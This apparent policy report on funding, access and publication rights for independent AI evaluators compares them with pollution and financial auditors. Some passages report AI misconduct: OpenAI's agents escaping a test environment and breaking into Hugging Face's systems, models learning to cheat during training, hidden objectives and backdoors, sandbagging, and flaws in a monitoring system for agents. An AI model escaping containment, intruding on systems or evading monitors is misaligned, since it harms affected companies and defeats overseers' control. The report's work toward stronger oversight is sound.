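The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though the 39% figure suggests that some auditors were still inventing readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

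About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

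The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained above the limit. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was slightly over. Truthful audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

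Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the bundle hides

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, and there were too few plants to test each one alone. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not which parts were necessary. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket a higher fee, or share it with the plant, if nobody checked their work. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. This economic reasoning is plausible, but they did not measure these effects.

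Auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year after the new system started, so the effect of this pay can be partly separated from that of the other changes. When the pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other plants. Because all the auditors in the new system started receiving it at the same time, something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

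The study's figures suggest that accuracy pay alone was not enough to make auditors report truthfully. The study estimates that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, but the highest and lowest pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about the fee would still have made more money by inventing readings. Reports had also become more truthful in the first year, before accuracy pay existed, so auditors probably feared losing their certificates or their place in the programme.

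Most proposals for AI adopt only one part of the Gujarat package. The experiment there provides no evidence that a central fund would help if companies still chose their evaluators.

A disagreement between two AI evaluators would also be weaker evidence that one of them was careless or biased than a disagreement between two pollution measurements. The colleges could repeat a measurement with the same equipment and procedure, but AI evaluators can get different scores for the same model because they used different prompts or one gave it more time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the effects might shrink in the longer run, for example if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

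### How AI evaluators are funded now

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most AI evaluation. METR relies on philanthropy. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses payment from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it must compete with these companies for staff, so it needs donors who can fund salaries that match theirs.

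METR refuses payment from developers but still depends on them for access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments published since 2023, and 19 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and anyone can download the weights of those models. A developer that keeps its weights private can end METR's work on its next model by refusing access.

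*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic alone could become a larger source of money for evaluation than the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public institutes. Its share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the institute's reported annual funding of £66 million.

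The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it was awkward to announce the direct payment and this view at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding until a better system exists. Anthropic is discussing a trial with METR, which would use its own money.

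Accenture does other business with Anthropic, and it earns much of its income by helping companies and governments deploy AI. The accounting firms were in a similar position in 1999, when their consulting work was worth more than their audits. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but give it more developers whose business it would want to keep.

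### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that no AI company own or govern its evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what they find. It also asks for funding arrangements that protect evaluators' income after an unflattering report.

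The letter does not rule out payment by the evaluated company. A flat fee formally satisfies the ban on payment that depends on findings. But if the company can decline to renew the contract after a bad report, the evaluator's future income still depends on what she finds. The condition on continued funding addresses this, and it is harder to meet. Anthropic could meet it, for example, by committing several years' fees in advance to an account it cannot freeze.

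The Forum's standard, AEF-1, defines terms for outside evaluations. The letter cites it as an example of how to codify such conditions, and cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three are members of the Forum, so adoption so far mainly shows that evaluators are willing to bind themselves to the standard.

Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, work for organisations that compete with Accenture for this role. They have an interest in a ban on other significant business, because it would exclude most large consulting firms and leave the field to specialists like their employers. The history of accounting still gives good reasons for the ban.

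### Shared funders and shared staff

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's 12 member organisations would fail their own test of independence. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities, many of them associated with effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Those charities fund the Forum's members, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the members.

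One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani has since co-founded a company that insures AI risks, signed the Forum's letter and contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposals for AI auditing. This overlap illustrates how few people fill these roles, though nothing about it is improper.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that oil companies' investors funded the organisations that evaluate those companies. He also quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, whose test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks many such outsiders would.

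When David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar criticism, METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This rules out the most direct kind of influence, but Bak-Coleman also worries about donors who hold stakes in AI companies. He expects supporters to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares. He argues that public trust still depends on the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

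The links he describes could bias reports, but the direction of that bias is unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer gentle reports about Anthropic. A donor who gives because he fears AI might prefer alarming ones, and so might the staff his money attracts. To find out, researchers could follow Strobl and Xia's approach and compare reports on the same model by evaluators inside and outside this network. Government institutes could supply some of the outside reports, although METR gets money from one of them.

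His criticism also weakens the case for a common remedy. The Forum wants companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. If the evaluators share donors, training and former employers, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to having the audited company pay the evaluator, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. One is a levy on the whole industry, which would make an evaluator's income depend less on satisfying any one company. Companies could still influence evaluators collectively if their own trade body ran the fund, and each company could still shop for a lenient evaluator if it made the appointment itself.

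A regulator could both run the fund and assign evaluators, which would come closest to the Gujarat design. That design worked partly because dozens of firms could do the same job. AI evaluators specialise, with Apollo Research focusing on deception and SecureBio on biology, so a lottery might have only one or two entrants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. This seems sensible for AI too, because an evaluator with a fixed term of several years could learn how a company works without worrying about renewal each year.

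The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose their own evaluators. Companies that sign the code must get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A rule like this increases demand for evaluators, including lenient ones.

Insurers could also pay for evaluations. A company that insures a developer against claims loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate evaluation. But if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two. Insurers also compete for customers, and a developer could choose one that asks for less testing. Insurers seem best suited to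 paying for evaluations of frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty code or leaked data.

Business customers could also pay, much as investors pay for some credit ratings, because they want to know about faults that would affect them. However, each would prefer to read a report that another customer paid for, and none has much reason to pay for tests of dangers that mainly affect third parties.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

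Replacing the evaluator every few years makes it easier to correct old concessions, because the newcomer has no past decisions to defend. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years, but let the audit firm stay. Moore and colleagues wanted the firm to change as well.

Gujarat already had that stricter rule, and auditors there still filed false reports on a large scale. Each replacement firm also needed plants to hire it. Rotation may limit loyalty to a particular client and the concessions that accumulate over time, but evaluators still have an incentive to please clients in general. Rotation also loses what the previous evaluator had learned about the company.

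A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between a company and its auditor. The one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lasts a year and applies only to a few senior posts, which Moore and colleagues considered clearly insufficient. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for AI auditors in both directions, since auditors may favour former or future colleagues at the company.

Long bans on former developer employees working as evaluators would shrink an already small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. Many people who understand how developers train their models learned it by working for one. A narrower rule could bar a former OpenAI employee from judging OpenAI's models for some years while allowing her to judge Google's.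 The evaluator can also publish which staff had conflicts and what they worked on, so that readers can give the result less weight.

### Inspecting the evaluators

Somebody also has to check the evaluators' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board that sets standards for US auditors, inspects their firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

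Internal checks are easier to overrule. Arthur Andersen had its own experts who were supposed to hold its auditors to high standards. When they objected to Enron's accounting, the firm's leaders overruled them.

An outside body is also open to influence, often through the details of its rules. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied against the proposal and increased their political donations, and the commission settled for making companies disclose the fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned many of these services, but it didn't ban tax advice, and it let the board it created grant exemptions case by case.

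An inspector can read an evaluator's files or repeat some of her tests, which can reveal false results that the files don't. The auditors in Gujarat had certificates and filed reports in the required format. An inspector who read only the reports would have seen nothing unusual, but re-measurements showed that some of the numbers were false.

Random checks work best on auditors with many clients. If an inspector re-measures each plant with a probability of 20%, an auditor who files false readings for ten plants has an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the tenth power). At the same rate of checking, an AI evaluator who writes three reports a year and falsifies them all would have a 51% chance. To lower that to the Gujarat auditor's 11%, the inspector would have to repeat tests from each report with a probability of about 52%. With so few reports, it would be simpler to repeat some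 tests from every one, as long as the developer lets the inspector use the same version of the model.

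## What outside evaluators may see, ask and publish

Developers control access to any model they have not released, so outside evaluators usually work by invitation. Whether they can contradict the developer depends on four rights: to choose the questions, to access systems and records, to speak to staff privately, and to publish.

Suppose a company's engineers switched off a safety monitor for two weeks during training. An evaluator whose agreed questions cover only the finished model will never ask about it. If she is allowed to ask, the company can show her logs that start after the gap. An engineer might mention the gap privately, but probably not with a manager in the room. If the evaluator finds out anyway, the company may call the details confidential and cut them from her report. Withholding any one of the four rights may be enough to keep the gap from the public.

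### Three levels of access

Most proposals focus on the right to access systems and records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this right into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, including its written reasoning. She also gets earlier checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. She can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The company describes its safeguards and the general contents of the training data, and briefly states what its own tests found. She has at least 20 business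 days.

Black-box testing can find obvious weaknesses and, when the safeguards are turned off, dangerous abilities they would normally hide, but it is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, an evaluator who samples 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

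AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can see the probability the model assigned to each possible token, so she can directly measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of a particular dangerous answer, but only if she has thought of that answer. She can also *fine-tune* the model (train it further on her own data), which sometimes brings out abilities that would otherwise stay hidden. The company also explains in detail how it ran its own tests.

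At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access. She can read and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. She also gets the company's full test reports and transcripts. This can expose abilities and bad behaviour that questioning the model misses, and may reveal sandbagging. But AL3 covers only what the company recorded and chose to hand over, and it doesn't give her the right to interview staff or publish.

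Actual access has often fallen short of the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They think the leading companies can clearly achieve AL2. But a longer test gives the company more time to change the model before release.

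### When more questions can replace deeper access

Companies resist deep access more than they resist extra queries, so it would help to know when queries are an adequate substitute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks (*probes*) to act as auditors. They varied how deeply each probe could access the audited model, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries.

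They tried three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect that the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Deep access, especially to the layers nearest the input |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from more queries and larger probes |

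In the lie-detection task, deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data, but using a larger probe still helped.

In the second task, the evaluated party doctors the evidence, and there access was decisive. Asking more questions can often make up for shallow access when an auditor trusts the answers and wants to measure discrimination, but not when she suspects the company of swapping answers. Whether a company can reasonably offer more queries in place of internal access therefore depends on the audit.

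These results are a rough guide. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. The probes learned from labelled examples, whereas an auditor facing a new model doesn't know in advance which of its answers are lies. Other methods might do better with the same resources. But Goyal and colleagues cite a language-model experiment that fits their second result. One team of auditors, which had the model's weights and training data, found an objective that the model's makers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

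### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days each, or at most 18 working days between them.

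OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. They could therefore examine what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun the episode with one detail changed, for instance to see whether the agents would have stopped if told that the target was real.

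They also had more material than they could read in six days. They wrote in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. He added that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

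Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch, because an investigator who reads only what an agent selected doesn't know what it left out. She could read a random sample of the records herself and count how often the agent missed something important, but that takes time too, so the limit on days on site also made the analysis less reliable.

Restricted access left the investigators' account incomplete, but it still embarrassed OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later wrote that they had revealed the scale of the incident. The investigators could also say publicly what restricted them.

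METR and Redwood had weaker publication rights in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each looked for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They had deep access to internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood said they had not checked the fixes.

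### Taking the company's word

METR's earlier reviews show how much an evaluator can do with evidence supplied by the company it evaluates. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. According to METR, Anthropic supplied non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this evidence.

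Existing documents are stronger evidence than written answers or interviews because their authors wrote them for another purpose, before METR asked, though the company still chose which ones to share. A written answer is the company's own statement, written by people who know what the reviewer is looking for. An interview is also the company's statement if the company picks the employee, but the reviewer can press for details and notice hesitation.

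The weakest form of disclosure is a yes-or-no answer. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is a real deterrent to hiding a contradiction, because someone at OpenAI would have had to make a false statement to do so. But METR did not learn the internal results from the attestation, and two sets of tests can agree because both missed the same thing.

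An evaluator who reviews a host's report can still disagree with it publicly. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

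METR could see these faults because they were faults of reasoning and method. A review of this kind might not have caught misreported survey results. METR also chose not to review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied substantially on this evidence, some of which the reviewers had seen through other projects.

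Companies also revise the reports under review. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised an update if later changes affected its opinions. Without such a record, a company could quote a favourable review of one version to support another.

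### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would embed outside evaluators and give them employee-level access. METR published its own proposals on 14 October. CNA reports that METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. METR also wanted evaluators experimenting on unreleased models to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

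Anthropic announced its programme the next day, and OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The table gives the main terms of each, and a dash marks a term missing from press accounts of the agreement.

| Evaluator and host | Length | What the evaluator examines | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | — | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | — | Anthropic must approve |
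| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | — | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
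| METR at OpenAI | — | One large training run | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with selected models and documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings |

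Anthropic's third tier is the closest to what METR asked for. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The last limit may restrict white-box work, since Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its structure.

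The first tier falls short of Anthropic's own standard. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists four conditions that evaluators of frontier models must meet, including freedom to publish without prior restrictions, which SecureBio lacks. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise those redactions publicly.

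Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, which sells security services, objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume" and that some of the material will go unread. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem.

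OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and each has its own terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through the company. OpenAI therefore learns what Apollo is pursuing before the relevant engineer does, and can help prepare the answer. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable.

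METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two also agreed provisionally on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but did not settle its scope. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

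### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

Critics immediately said that this was not employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the METR project extremely narrow, though he thinks the four projects are a reasonable first step.

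Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who left OpenAI that autumn, wrote that in his last week there he watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI describes the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme. It says it wrote its procedures with input from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also says the industry has not yet standardised such terms. According to ITPro, OpenAI also links the agreements to a voluntary accord that it and other companies signed at the White House, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls.

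All of this can be true even if Altman has not kept his promise. An OpenAI employee who studies misaligned behaviour can ask a colleague on another team about recent events, but Apollo's researchers can ask only the staff OpenAI has put on a list. Still, the agreements go well beyond a week of black-box testing. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues believed that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November Goodfire had agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

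The right to choose the questions remains the weakest of the four at OpenAI. METR has some freedom within one training run, but it cannot choose to examine another. If the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR could do excellent work and still honestly report that it had found nothing serious.

### How redaction distorts a report

The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic had changed its position by 8 October.

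Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

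A right to redact confidential information can give a company nearly as much control as a right to approve publication. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a company with such a contract could block nearly any finding without claiming a veto.

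Redaction can distort a report even when every cut is justified. Suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards, of which six hold and four fail. A detailed account of each failure would tell an attacker how to get past a safeguard, so the company removes all four. The published report then describes six tests and six successes. Descriptions of failures are more likely than descriptions of successes to contain dangerous details, so a company that redacts only for good security reasons will still tend to remove unfavorable results.

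An evaluator can correct much of the false impression that redactions create by disclosing what the company removed. For example, a company might remove all four failures from a report on ten safeguards. If the evaluator may say that it cut four results, all of them failures, readers can work out that 40% of the safeguards failed, though not how badly. If she may say only that the company made redactions, readers know that the six successes are not all the results. If she may not mention the redactions, readers will probably think that every safeguard held.

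The terms of METR and Redwood's summer project on monitoring did not let them disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own. They did disclose that OpenAI had the right to redact, so readers of the public summary knew that material might have been removed but not whether any had been.

More often, the company leaves the conclusion in the report but redacts the evidence for it. An evaluator might write that a monitor misses many attacks, and the company might remove the transcripts that prove it. If the company then replies that the attacks were unrealistic, the reader can't judge whether they were. If the redaction is disclosed, the reader knows that the evidence exists and that the evaluator has seen it. The reader can then rely on the evaluator's judgement, but still can't check it.

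This makes it valuable for the evaluator to assess the redactions as well. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. If Apollo cannot confirm this from logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to something damaging about itself. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A reader could reasonably take a refusal as a bad sign, although OpenAI might also refuse because the engineer was wrong.

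### Trade secrets and security

The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals, which is reasonable because METR works with most of the leading developers. A METR researcher who has seen how one company trains its models will still know it when she works with the next, even if she never discloses it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had in earlier projects.

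There are also security risks, because a helpful-only model would assist an attacker and evaluators are themselves targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

Charnock and colleagues argue that standard precautions can address most of the security risks of giving outside evaluators access. Evaluators can study a model through an interface while its weights stay on the company's servers, read sensitive documents on site, and use accounts that expire and log what the evaluators open. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Banks and drug companies have long shown secrets to inspectors under similar rules.

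Some precautions also weaken the evaluation. Companies have discussed having an employee watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An observer may prevent theft but also hears every question, and staff will speak less freely with an observer present. A ban on working at two laboratories would stop evaluators from comparing companies directly, and few evaluators are available.

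Information that companies regard as secret can also be the most important evidence. For example, the details of how a company rewards a model in training are commercially valuable, and they may also explain why the model learned to cheat. Confidentiality is a good reason to control where such details go, but a weaker reason to keep them from an evaluator who works on the company's own machines. It also doesn't justify letting the company decide which of its employees the evaluator may interview.

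### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three employees, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment.

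Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

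OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of OpenAI's researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. They did not say what the three researchers had shared.

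The two sides agree that the dispute involves information that passed to outsiders. They disagree about whether the three were allowed to share it and whether that was the true reason for the dismissals. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because OpenAI holds the findings of its investigation and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Korbak's role in the Hugging Face investigation makes the timing look bad. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* points out that the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, did not say they were connected to that investigation.

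The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more guarded with evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outsiders, but doesn't know what they shared, can protect herself only by saying little. Wang warned that staff would draw this conclusion. Evaluators would find it hard to tell an engineer who is holding back from one who has nothing to report.

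The private interviews that METR proposed would help only partly. If a company selects the employees, it knows who spoke and can guess who revealed any damaging fact that appears in a report. A written rule about what staff may share would protect them better. Anthropic's staff may tell METR whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from a few named categories, so they can work out in advance whether an answer is allowed. They would be safer still if the company could not punish them for answers within those limits, and if someone outside the company decided disputed cases.

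## Evidence gathered without the evaluated party

Even an embedded evaluator sees only what the company has recorded and agreed to show her. Financial auditors have the same problem, and they deal with it partly by asking third parties. If a company claims to have money in a bank, the auditor asks the bank to confirm it.

### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees US auditors. Under *AS 1105*, its general standard on evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence that reaches her through someone else. A bank statement handed over by the client comes from an outside source, but the auditor didn't obtain it directly, so the client could have changed it.

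For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how the client received and stored an electronic document from an outside source. They must then test whether the client modified the document, or test the controls that should have prevented this.

According to the PCAOB, auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by gathering more of the same type, and questioning a company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. By that standard, an AI developer's answers to an evaluator's questions could not alone show that a safeguard works, however many questions the evaluator asked.

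### A bank confirmation, step by step

Say a company reports €500 million in an account at a foreign bank. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) describes how an auditor should confirm the balance:

1. The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm. A client with a fictitious account would leave it off the list.
2. She identifies someone at the bank who would know the balance, and makes sure that the address is right. She also considers whether that person has a reason to favour the client.
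3. She writes the request. She can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank may produce better evidence, because the bank has to look the figure up, but fewer banks may reply.
4. She sends the request straight to the bank. She can use an electronic service to carry the messages, but not if the client is able to override the service's controls.
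5. The bank replies straight to her. If it replies to the client instead, she asks it to send the answer again. A reply from an unexpected address, or one with no signature, suggests that somebody may have intercepted or altered it.
6. If no reply comes, she follows up. An answer by telephone alone counts as no reply. She may then look for other evidence, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's own secure website.

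She could also ask the bank to write back only if it disagrees. This gives much weaker evidence, since silence might mean nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

Thomson Reuters reports that the revised standard added a requirement for US auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, although most already did. Auditors can instead look at the bank's records directly, and some banks offer read-only access for this.

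### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

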